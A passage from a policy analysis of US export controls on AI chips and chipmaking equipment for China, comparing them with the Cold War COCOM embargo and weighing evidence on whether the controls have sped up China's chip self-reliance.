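If Washington stopped using a race to AGI to justify the existing controls, allied support for them probably wouldn't weaken much. The Dutch and Japanese governments based those controls on military use, dependence and their own industries, and those reasons would remain. Cooperation might even become easier. A government that only wants to keep good chips out of weapons can accept controls on a short list of machines. Cutting off older factories and repairs is much harder to justify unless the aim is to reduce China's total computing power, which Washington has more reason to want if it believes China is racing toward AGI.

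The allies acted when the United States pressed them, and some American politicians apply that pressure because they want to win in AI. If those politicians lost interest, the Netherlands and Japan might gradually allow more sales, whatever their own reasons for the controls.

American chip sales to China are the greater threat to allied support, because they undercut the military reason for the controls, which the allies do share. A Dutch minister would have to tell ASML not to sell a machine because SMIC might use it to make chips for the Chinese army, while Nvidia sells China better chips than SMIC can make. American companies would earn money in China and the US government would collect its 25 per cent tariff, while the Dutch would bear much of the cost of restraint.

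If chipmaking machines are a more lasting risk than chips, as Amodei argued, a government could reasonably allow some chip sales and still block sales of the machines. An ally could accept this reasoning and still object that the Americans had chosen the version of the controls under which they give up less.

So far, there is no sign that this inconsistency has led the Netherlands or Japan to drop its 2023 controls, even after Washington approved H200 sales in January 2026. The main Dutch objections in November were about sovereignty, lost business and Chinese innovation, not Nvidia. Such sales probably make allies less willing to go further, but that is an inference. The December defence package would only partly solve the problem. Another of its measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but, as Eastland describes it, would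 not block the H200.

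## What does the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc show?

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). The embargo covered goods such as computers, machine tools and telephone equipment. Its members didn't defend it as a way to reach one decisive invention first, so its record is evidence of what technology controls can do when their purpose isn't to win a race.

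### How COCOM worked

COCOM grew to 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that it never had a treaty behind it because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc. Delegates met regularly in Paris and kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear goods, and "dual-use" goods, which had both civilian and military applications. The dual-use list, which included computers, caused most of the arguments.

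COCOM's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could keep a product off the lists or block an exception. A company that wanted to sell a listed product asked its own government, which then had to persuade the other members that the product no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. When relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, governments requested thousands of exceptions a year. The United States was among them, and the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it build more accurate missiles. A government could also ignore COCOM, which had no power to punish it.

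### From economic warfare to a military test

Mastanduno's history of COCOM, *Economic Containment* (1993), distinguishes economic warfare from a strategic embargo. Economic warfare means withholding anything that would strengthen an adversary's economy, on the theory that a poorer country can support only a weaker army. A strategic embargo withholds only goods that would add directly to military power. A ban on oil-drilling equipment would normally be economic warfare, while a ban on missile guidance systems would be a strategic embargo.

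The line between them is hard to maintain, as Førland (1991) shows in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*. He sets out an argument from comparative advantage, in which a product is strategic if the adversary needs it but makes it inefficiently. If the Soviet Union needs 100 engineers to develop a factory computer but can buy it abroad with what 20 engineers earn in exports, buying it frees 80 engineers to design missiles, so even a factory computer has military value. Førland notes that attempts to control strategic goods in both world wars ended in embargoes on almost everything.

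COCOM's embargo started close to economic warfare. The United States pressed to deny the Soviet bloc a broad range of goods, especially during the Korean War, while Western European governments wanted to keep more of their trade with the East. After the armistice of 1953, the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, called for substantially relaxing the controls. The members cut the lists of embargoed goods in 1954 and again in 1958, leaving roughly a strategic embargo. Lind and Mastanduno think it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its aim was narrow.

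Washington didn't always keep to that aim. Presidents Carter and Reagan tightened export restrictions in response to the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. Exporters complained of "light switch" diplomacy, because a sale that was legal when they signed the contract might be illegal by the time they shipped the goods.

Neither economic warfare nor a strategic embargo depends on a race to a single invention. If an embargo keeps Soviet submarines noisier for five years, NATO benefits throughout those years, regardless of what either side invents next. The military and economic reasons for the chip controls don't depend on such a race either. But the 2022 rules may have had a different motive. Brookings quotes the historian Chris Miller, who says "the real cause" was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would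 drive progress in AI. One can believe that more computing power steadily improves AI without believing in a race to AGI, but that belief is still closer to the race argument than anything in COCOM's history.

### Copying the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another and had little software. At the end of 1967 the Soviet government decided to build machines that would run IBM's programs, and several Eastern European countries joined the project, known as the Unified System or Ryad. The engineers could study IBM's manuals and software and design their own circuits to carry out the same instructions, without reproducing every part. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) describes many of the bloc's computers as "functional duplicates"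 of obsolete Western systems.

The Soviet bloc's first Ryad computers went into production around 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360. By then IBM was selling the System/370. The bloc's counterpart to the System/370 followed in the late 1970s, again roughly seven years behind. By this crude measure, copying kept the gap from growing but didn't close it.

The embargo can't explain all of the delay. About three of the first seven years passed before Moscow decided to copy a design that IBM was advertising publicly. Producing the machines took another four or five years. The embargo probably mattered more at this stage, because the engineers couldn't freely buy Western components, disk drives and test equipment or ask IBM for help.

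Central planning would have slowed the Soviets even without the embargo. The state judged factory managers by whether they met production quotas, so a manager who stopped to introduce a new product risked missing them. The computers that did arrive often went to the wrong place. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Industrial ministries also asked several intelligence agencies to obtain identical machines.

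The Soviet Union could buy Western chemical plants legally, but the economist Philip Hanson found that these imports left it dependent on more imports rather than able to build good plants itself. This suggests that it would probably have lagged in computers even without COCOM. Hanson still thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Lind and Mastanduno put more weight on planning failures and conclude that the Soviet Union held itself back more than COCOM did.

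Estimates of the effect in years are less reliable. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But the Pentagon wanted tighter controls, and it attributed the whole decline of about six years to these acquisitions. If it was right, a tighter embargo could have prevented much of that decline.

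There is better evidence that the embargo made Western technology slower and more expensive for the Soviet Union to get. A KGB officer code-named Farewell gave French intelligence papers on the Soviet effort to acquire technology. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) reported that, according to these papers, the Soviet Union obtained only about a third of what it wanted each year. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for illegal purchases. Yet 70 per cent of the Western items it targeted and obtained were under some form of export control, so the embargo seldom stopped a determined buyer.

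### Know-how and propellers

In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that US export controls had the wrong targets. It wanted to control manufacturing know-how and critical production equipment first, and finished products mainly where they had direct military value. The task force defined technology as the know-how to design and manufacture products, as distinct from science or the products themselves. Someone who learns to make computers can make thousands and then improve on them, instead of having only the one they bought. The Pentagon responded with a list of militarily critical technologies in 15 broad areas.

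The reasoning is sound, and it favours controls on chipmaking machines over controls on chips. The October 2022 rules partly followed it by also targeting know-how, as Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* points out. But know-how is even harder than products to divide into civilian and military. Bucy's group even argued that widespread use of computers, including in commerce, improved the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. On that view, applying a technology is itself a danger because it teaches a whole society to use it. The argument would justify restricting AI in Chinese factories and offices whether or not anyone there was pursuing AGI, and it turns a strategic embargo almost back into economic warfare. After the invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its partners to tighten limits on ordinary personal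 computers.

The most notorious breach of the embargo involved production equipment. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine supplied a Leningrad shipyard with milling machines for ship propellers, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, published by the American diplomats' association AFSA, values the sale at $17 million. According to Galeev and Sastry, the exporters disguised it with Japanese paperwork for older, permitted models and Norwegian paperwork for civilian spare parts. Toshiba had turned down Soviet buyers before, but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar machines.

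Such machines can shape curved blades precisely, which makes a propeller quieter. American officials said the sale had made Soviet submarines much harder to track. The claim is plausible but hard to prove, because Soviet submarines were already getting quieter in the late 1970s, and the American naval spy John Walker had helped Moscow understand how easily the US Navy could hear them.

The affair became public in 1987. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. A 1988 law barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and most government purchases from its parent company. Galeev and Sastry attribute some of the anger to fear of Japanese competition. Other smuggling cases had helped Soviet missile and aircraft designers but provoked far less anger.

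### What the embargo cost

The National Academies' 1987 study is still the best-known attempt to add up the costs. Its consultants estimated that national security controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985 and reduced employment by nearly 200,000 jobs.

| Loss in 1985 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Sales to other non-communist countries | 5.9 |
| Sales to communist countries | 1.4 |
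| Companies' administrative costs | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Licences denied | 0.5 |
| Profits on foreign affiliates' sales | 0.5 |
| Total | 9.3 |

Almost two-thirds of the loss came from trade with friendly countries. American exporters needed licences for many products that their competitors could sell more easily, and foreign customers needed American permission to resell them. In a survey for the study, 38 per cent of companies said existing customers had told them they preferred suppliers outside the United States to avoid these rules. The consultants compared the actual system with one in which every COCOM member applied the same controls. So the $9.3 billion is mostly the loss from having stricter controls than the allies, and it excludes the cost of the shared embargo.

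The benefits are even harder to measure. A 1985 Pentagon-sponsored study examined 79 rejected applications to sell important technology to the Soviet bloc. It estimated that approving them would have forced the United States and NATO to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion on defence over 13 years. The academies' panel objected that the study hadn't checked whether the Soviet Union could get the same technology elsewhere, or could use it. The panel also found no support in the study's text for a more popular figure of $20 billion to $50 billion a year, which the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* repeated. The cost and benefit estimates aren't comparable, because the first covers the whole American system for one year and the second covers only 79 proposed sales over 13 years.

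Supporters and opponents both treated the study as an attack on the embargo. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that controls had "not significantly improved" national security, and Stephen Bryen of the Pentagon said the panel's recommendations would "unwind what is a very effective program" (Los Angeles Times, *High-Tech Curbs Backed*, 1987). The panel itself was milder in its report, affirming a "compelling justification" for controls but wanting officials to concentrate on fewer products. One American customs officer abroad had told the panel that his colleagues spent most of their time "chasing after PCs".

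The 1991 National Academies panel was firmer about the cause of the losses, attributing them almost entirely to rules that only the United States applied. It found no good estimate of the cost to computer makers and thought the controls were at most a secondary reason for their decline. COCOM's members had already removed about a third of the controlled categories from their lists in June 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall.

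### Stricter on China, then looser

For most of its history, COCOM treated China differently from the Soviet Union. In 1949 President Truman's advisers recommended light controls on China, hoping that trade with Japan and the West would keep it from depending on Moscow. The Korean War ended that policy. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* recounts that the United States imposed a total embargo in December 1950, and that from 1952 COCOM's members restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. They created a separate committee, CHINCOM, to do so. Allied support for this "China differential" faded after the armistice, and the differential ended in 1957, though the American embargo lasted until 1971.

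By the 1980s the differential had reversed. China had become a partner against the Soviet Union, and Washington let it buy weapons, as well as technology at levels "twice as high" as those allowed for Moscow. In 1985, 95 per cent of American licence applications to COCOM concerned China. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States stopped arms transfers, and COCOM postponed further relaxation of its controls.

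China was a communist state throughout, so the controls changed with its behaviour and its usefulness to Washington. Western governments used them to punish a war, reward an alignment and protest against a massacre. The strict phase also seems to have shifted China's trade away from non-communist countries, whose share fell from 71 per cent in 1950 to 26 per cent in 1954, by Gray's figures. It is less clear that the embargo helped cause the later Sino-Soviet split by driving China into an unhappy dependence on Moscow. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, three years after the differential ended, and the two governments had many other quarrels.

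### The comparison with AI chips

| Point | COCOM and computers | AI chips now | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Few at first, many by 1991 | Very few for the best chips and machines | Easier |
| Civilian market | Small Soviet-bloc market | Very large Chinese market | Harder |
| Trade ties | Warsaw Pact at most 10 per cent of members' trade | China a leading partner of most suppliers | Harder |
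| Speed of change | New IBM generation after about six years | New Nvidia generation about every two years | Mixed |
| Allied consensus | Common lists, agreed unanimously | Separate national rules | Harder |
| Remote access | Buyers mostly needed the machine | Buyers can rent chips abroad | Harder to detect, easier to reverse |

The small number of suppliers is the main advantage the United States has today. The 1991 panel found that anyone with moderate skills could assemble a computer of significant power from parts sold by companies inside and outside COCOM. Nobody can assemble an equivalent of Nvidia's best chips that way. A single smuggled computer could also help a Soviet design bureau, whose engineers could take it apart and study it. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of AI chips, so one smuggled chip is nearly useless for that purpose, and a leaky embargo can still hold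 back training.

Trade, however, makes controls on China harder to sustain than the embargo on the Soviet bloc. The bloc bought so little from COCOM's members that the embargo cost most of them little money, and it had few ways to retaliate. China buys far more and can withhold rare earths. Under COCOM, customers who avoided American rules mostly went to Japanese or European competitors, whereas a Chinese customer who can't buy from Nvidia may go to Huawei and help pay for its next chip.

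Fast progress helps a government keep a rival behind, because copies go out of date sooner, but it also makes fixed limits obsolete. COCOM's members defined supercomputers by a level of performance that stayed almost the same for years, until some desktop workstations exceeded it and officials were applying burdensome checks to ordinary machines. The limit in the remote-access rule of November 2026 could become obsolete in the same way. It already allows fewer than half as many B200s as H100s, and it would allow only 83 of a chip four times as powerful as the B200. Unless BIS raises the limit, the rule will eventually cover customers with modest needs.

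COCOM's members were always less united than they appear in hindsight. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Siberian gas pipeline by extending American sanctions to them. Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to honour the contracts. The governments resisted even though Soviet troops were stationed in the middle of Germany. The Netherlands and South Korea have less reason to see China as an immediate threat, so the current dispute over the MATCH Act is a fairly predictable result of using American law to bind allies.

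COCOM never dealt with a close equivalent of remote access. Its members could refuse to ship a mainframe, but they had little control over it after it shipped. When a chip's owner rents it out remotely, customs officers have nothing to inspect, but the owner keeps control of the chip.

### Who cites COCOM, and what carries over

Supporters of controls on China tend to argue from the outcome of the Cold War. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits export controls with a "critical role" in helping the West prevail. AFSA points to how hard Moscow lobbied against them. Galeev and Sastry write that COCOM "for all intents and purposes" worked. The lobbying is decent evidence that the embargo hurt, but it doesn't show how much. The West's richer economies and better companies would have given it a lead anyway.

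The critics use the same history to predict that controls will spread, leak and divide allies. Lind and Mastanduno expect these problems to be worse with China, which is more important to world trade and much better at learning from foreign technology. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, notes that 37 other governments joined the United States in restricting exports to Russia in 2022, but that it acted alone when it restricted chip exports to China that October. He doubts that unilateral controls can protect even US security. In *The New Normal of US-China Economic Warfare* (2025), Lind and Mastanduno accept that controls can slow China down, and ask Washington to keep them few and tie them to specific security reasons rather than abandon them.

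The biggest difference, as the critics say, is that Soviet planning itself caused much of the technological lag that COCOM was meant to produce. Nobody should expect a similar handicap in Chinese companies that already lead the world in batteries and solar panels, so the Soviet lag is a poor forecast of the Chinese one. The embargo's leaks are a weaker guide to the present than the critics suggest, because frontier AI needs so many chips from so few suppliers. The administrative lessons carry over best, namely that fixed thresholds go out of date and that rules stricter than the allies' send business elsewhere.

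COCOM also shows that a government can sustain technology controls for decades without believing in a race. But controls meant only to keep a rival a few years behind have no obvious end point, whereas a race ends when somebody wins. A government can always find another civilian product with some military value. COCOM's members shortened their lists of controlled goods when tensions eased, but they closed the organisation only after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

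## Have the controls made China more self-reliant?

Chinese leaders wanted their own chips long before the October 2022 controls, so their continuing effort to make them isn't evidence that the controls had any effect. Critics make the narrower claim that China has moved further or faster toward self-reliance because of the controls. If they are right, this counts against the controls whatever China wants AI for, because the United States can't cut off China's supply of chips made in China, whether they are used to train a frontier model or to run a factory.

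Self-reliance can mean the share of chips that Chinese customers buy from Chinese companies, or the number of good chips that China can make. Export controls can raise that share while holding production down, so it matters which one a figure measures.

### Before October 2022

China set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019 with about 204 billion. The 2015 industrial plan Made in China 2025 aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. Beijing also restricted foreign companies' access to the market as Chinese companies learned to replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

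The money achieved less than planners had hoped. The market researcher IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, supplied 12.7 per cent of the country's chip market in 2011 and 16.7 per cent in 2021. Chinese customers were part of the problem. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* calls their adoption in this period of the more advanced Chinese chips and machines "relatively anemic". A phone maker had little reason to risk an unproven chip when it could buy a better one from an American company.

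American restrictions had begun to change this before 2022. In April 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and recovered only because President Trump lifted the ban. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC, which made its processors. Huawei responded with a plan to "design out" American parts and chip-design software. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* defines designing out as finding other sources for the same technology, and designing around as developing something new that makes the American technology unnecessary.

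These earlier measures make it harder to date the effect of the controls. The research firm TechInsights found SMIC's first 7-nanometre chip in July 2022, three months before the October rules appeared. Those rules therefore can't have prompted the chip, although it is often cited as an example of their effect. The measures against Huawei and SMIC may have prompted it.

### What Beijing has done since

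In May 2024, China announced a third chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. In yuan, it is about as large as the first two combined.

The government has also put pressure on buyers. It has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and admitted few H200s. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials had told chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, describes a planned network of data centres that would use 80 per cent Chinese technology, but doubts that Chinese factories can make enough chips for it by 2028. Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, reports that Beijing put direct pressure on the big AI companies, although people in the industry told him that the shift to local chips had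 been building for years.

Companies seem to be complying. In a June 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence survey, Chinese technology executives said 30 per cent of their AI chip spending went to local chips and they expected the share to rise to 46 per cent over the next 12 months, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*.

### What China can make

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent to 678,000. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives Nvidia 34 per cent of the market and Huawei 28 per cent, citing Reuters for IDC's figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put its share at zero in May, which is hard to reconcile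 with the 34 per cent figure unless IDC counted smuggled chips or old stock.

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's best. Its Ascend 910C does about 800 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 800 by 16 gives a total processing performance of 12,800, about four-fifths of an H100's and a third of a B200's. In September 2025 Huawei announced that the Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, would do 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance of 8,000, lower than the 910C's.

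Some of these chips are also less Chinese than the market statistics suggest, because analysts usually count a chip as "domestic" if a Chinese company designed and sold it, wherever its parts were made. Bloomberg reported that TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C in 2025 and found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the TSMC parts through intermediaries and stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. As these stocks run out, Huawei has to rely on what SMIC and Chinese memory makers can produce.

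SMIC's output depends on how many wafers it can process and on its yield, the share of the chips on each wafer that work. The 910C combines two pieces of silicon, called dies, so

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ 2

VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI* reports the bank Morgan Stanley's estimate that China could process only about 8,000 wafers a month in 2025 at 12 nanometres or finer. If a wafer holds 80 large dies and a chip like the 910C uses two, that would make 96,000 chips a month at a yield of 30 per cent and 160,000 at 50 per cent. Morgan Stanley expected capacity to reach 20,000 wafers a month in 2027, 42,000 in 2028 and 50,000 in 2030, with yields improving to about 50 per cent. Better yields would therefore account for some of the expected growth in chip output, but most of it has to come from more machines.

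High-bandwidth memory may be the tighter limit. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has begun to produce HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

China has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in production. Harithas of CSIS wrote that Huawei was reportedly testing a prototype, with volume production planned for 2027. In December 2025 Reuters described a prototype in Shenzhen, built with the help of former ASML engineers, that could generate EUV light but hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial production. Chinese engineers know the method works,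 which should save them time, but they still have to make or find mirrors and light sources that very few companies can supply. In late 2026, a Chinese industry expert quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* still named the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck.

### The forecast of 90 per cent

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS forecast that Chinese companies could supply 83 per cent of the country's AI chips in 2027 and 88 per cent in 2028, up from a little over 40 per cent in 2025. Several newspapers reported the forecast in late November 2026, a week after the remote-access rule.

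UBS assumed that demand would keep growing quickly as companies built data centres and used more AI agents, and that Beijing would go on supporting local suppliers. According to etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】瑞銀證券：中國國產AI加速卡市場2030年或達約2萬億元* (2026), it also assumed that factory capacity and high-bandwidth memory would be scarcest in 2026 and 2027, that the shortage would ease from 2028 as Chinese production grew, and that supply would roughly match demand by 2030. The forecast therefore depends on SMIC and CXMT overcoming much of the shortage that the equipment controls are meant to create.

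The 88 per cent is a share of chips sold, so it leaves out unmet demand. UBS expected Chinese companies to ship 5.5 million chips in 2028 and said this would be 20 to 30 per cent below estimated demand, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. If UBS meant demand for all AI chips, Chinese companies would meet 70 to 80 per cent of it, and China would be short of chips while buying little from abroad.

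Other forecasts differ in what they count and when:

| Source | Measure | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Share of China's AI chip market | Just over 40% (2025) | 88% (2028) |
| TrendForce | Share of sales of high-end AI chips | 45% (2025) | Nearly 90% (2026) |
| Morgan Stanley | Self-sufficiency in AI chips | 42% (2025) | 70% (2030) |
| IDC (a count, not a forecast) | Share of AI chips shipped | 41% (2025) | 64% (first half of 2026) |

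As recently as December 2025, the research firm TrendForce predicted that Chinese chips would supply only about 50 per cent of the country's market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The forecast nearly doubled within months, so it deserves little confidence, though the earlier figure underestimated the shift to Chinese chips.

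All these figures measure chip volumes or sales, not quality. A less favourable estimate comes from a Chinese think tank cited by Global Times, which puts China at 6 per cent of the world's AI chip supply in the first half of 2026 but 20 to 30 per cent of demand. That would mean China produced between a fifth and a third of the AI chips it wanted.

Some of the rise in the Chinese share would have happened even if Chinese companies had not sold a single extra chip, because fewer foreign chips arrived. 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%* reports IDC's totals, from which the effect can be worked out. In 2025 Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million of about four million chips, or 825,000 per half-year. In the first half of 2026 they shipped about 1.28 million of two million, and foreign companies shipped the other 720,000. Had Chinese shipments stayed at 825,000, the Chinese share would still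 have been

825,000 ÷ (825,000 + 720,000) ≈ 53 per cent

About half of the rise from 41 to 64 per cent came from the fall in foreign supply and the rest from higher Chinese shipments.

### What the causal studies found

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, offers the best evidence that restrictions push Chinese companies toward Chinese suppliers. The researchers matched 732 Chinese organisations from three American control lists, including the Entity List, with a database of who supplies whom. They then compared American companies that had sold to a listed organisation with similar companies in the same industry that hadn't.

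The affected American suppliers dropped listed customers, as the law intended. They also became more likely to drop unlisted Chinese customers, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, the suppliers found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected when the listings became public, a combined loss of $130 billion. The listed Chinese companies formed new links with Chinese suppliers. They also bought more from foreign suppliers outside the controls, and Crosignani and colleagues give ASML as an example.

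This is good evidence that listed companies replace American suppliers, partly with Chinese ones. But the new suppliers may be worse or more expensive, and the data don't show whether they are. The period studied also ends around the time of the first country-wide chip rules, so the results mostly reflect restrictions on named companies.

Studies of patents suggest that Chinese companies also invent more under pressure. CEPA's *US China tech controls face problematic diagnosis* cites one that covers controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019 and concludes that they caused Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". In a 2024 article in *Management Science*, Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used American and Chinese patents to measure how far the two countries' technology had separated in each field. They found that separation was associated with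 more Chinese patents but lower productivity and market value for Chinese firms. This could be because engineers were spending their time reinventing things they could once have bought.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* often appears in this debate, but it covers 30 American and allied chip companies and no Chinese ones. Andreas Schumacher compared the companies' research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. Companies affected by the October 2022 rules raised their spending by 68 per cent, and the others raised theirs by 27 per cent. He doesn't credit the controls for the larger increase, because the affected companies were the ones selling into the AI boom. Still, the result weakens the chipmakers' argument that they need Chinese sales to fund their research. Schumacher leaves open whether American companies are losing their Chinese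 market because of the controls or because of Beijing's policy.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines software instead of chips. The researchers counted how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, copied projects related to language models in the weeks around four American policy events, three of them export controls. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American group. Chinese researchers also published relatively more after 2022 on making AI work with less compute. Jin and colleagues conclude that the controls may have encouraged a more open and resilient Chinese ecosystem, but they claim only an association.

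Even the association is shaky. The study identified Chinese developers by the hour of their activity, assigning everything up to hour 17 to China. GitHub normally records time in UTC, so this would put Europe's working day and New York's morning in the Chinese group. The study's window around the December 2024 controls also seems to include the release of DeepSeek's V3 model, which gave developers another reason to copy Chinese projects.

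### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe a China with the same subsidies and ambitions but no American controls. Crosignani and colleagues could compare suppliers affected by a listing with suppliers that weren't. A country-wide ban applies to every Chinese buyer on the same day, so it leaves no unaffected Chinese buyers to compare against.

Comparing China before and after the ban doesn't solve the problem either. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the first chip rule, and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. Chinese chip designers would have grown quickly even if Nvidia had been free to sell any chip in China. Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) also reports that Chinese factories bought foreign equipment early, which makes the comparison even less clear.

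Other Chinese industries give conflicting hints about what would have happened without the controls. China came to lead in solar panels and electric cars without a foreign embargo. But Western companies also kept selling China engines for passenger jets, and it still depends on them despite a long effort to build its own.

The timing of the shift to Chinese chips doesn't fully support either side. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the market before the controls. Its share has fallen since, which fits the critics' claim. But the Chinese share rose especially fast between 2025 and the first half of 2026, when Washington was allowing more sales and Beijing was turning them down, so the immediate cause was Chinese policy. Beijing's distrust of American supply, in turn, owed much to earlier bans, including the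 sudden one on the H20 in April 2025. Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, told The Business Times that Huang, in arguing for chip sales to China, had also alerted Beijing to the danger of relying on them.

The controls probably made Chinese companies adopt local AI chips sooner than they otherwise would have. The slow progress before 2018 and the New York Fed results both support this. It is unclear how much sooner, and there is much less evidence that the controls have increased the number of good chips China can make.

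### Chip bans and equipment bans

A ban on chips helps Chinese designers by sending them Nvidia's customers, whose money and feedback help them improve. That money has started to arrive. Global Times reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose 367 per cent at the chip designer MetaX and nearly nineteenfold at its rival Moore Threads, though each took in only about 1.5 billion yuan.

A ban on equipment limits what these designers can do with the money. Huawei can design a better chip, but it still needs SMIC to make it, and Hindustan Times attributes much of SMIC's slow expansion to the difficulty of getting advanced machines. Orders are already waiting, so another billion yuan in sales won't produce many more chips this year if there are no machines to buy.

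The equipment ban also creates a protected market for Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA, which sells machines for etching and depositing thin films. Beijing's rule that half of new equipment must be Chinese adds to that protection. Denying China machines therefore has the same side effect that critics see in denying it chips, but the effect should take longer to appear. Chip designers can hire TSMC-trained engineers and use established software to produce a new design in a few years, whereas an advanced lithography machine needs thousands of specialised parts, many of which have only one good supplier.

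### Would selling chips but not machines slow self-reliance?

If chip bans help Chinese designers and equipment bans hold them back, that is an argument for selling China chips but not the equipment to make them. Lutnick and Huang hoped that chip sales would keep Chinese companies dependent, but the Congressional Research Service also records the objection that sales would fill a gap China can't yet fill itself.

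The objection is convincing for the next year or two. By UBS's figures, Chinese companies will ship 3.7 million AI chips in 2027, 20 to 30 per cent below demand. That leaves room for roughly 0.9 to 1.6 million foreign chips before Chinese companies lose any sales. American sales would do some harm to Huawei's prospects by lowering the prices it can charge and keeping more programmers on Nvidia's software. But Huawei would still sell everything it could make, and China would have more compute.

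American chips could take many more customers from Huawei once supply catches up with demand, which UBS expects around 2030. But by then Beijing will be able to manage without American chips and will have less reason to let them in. It refused most H200s while Chinese companies were short of chips, which suggests that it would protect Huawei even more firmly once the shortage ended.

Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by The Business Times think that businesses that use AI increasingly choose chips by the cost of running a model rather than by peak performance, and that Chinese chips are winning orders on that basis. If China mainly applies AI, it can therefore do without Nvidia sooner than if it races to train the largest models, and selling it chips would do less to keep it dependent.

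Denying China chipmaking equipment would probably slow its progress toward self-reliance, with or without chip sales. Selling it chips as well would slow that progress only a little further at best, and only if Beijing let the chips in. The case for selling chips therefore has to rest mostly on other benefits, such as revenue, while the case for denying them has to rest mostly on what China would do with the extra compute.

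## How much time do the controls buy?

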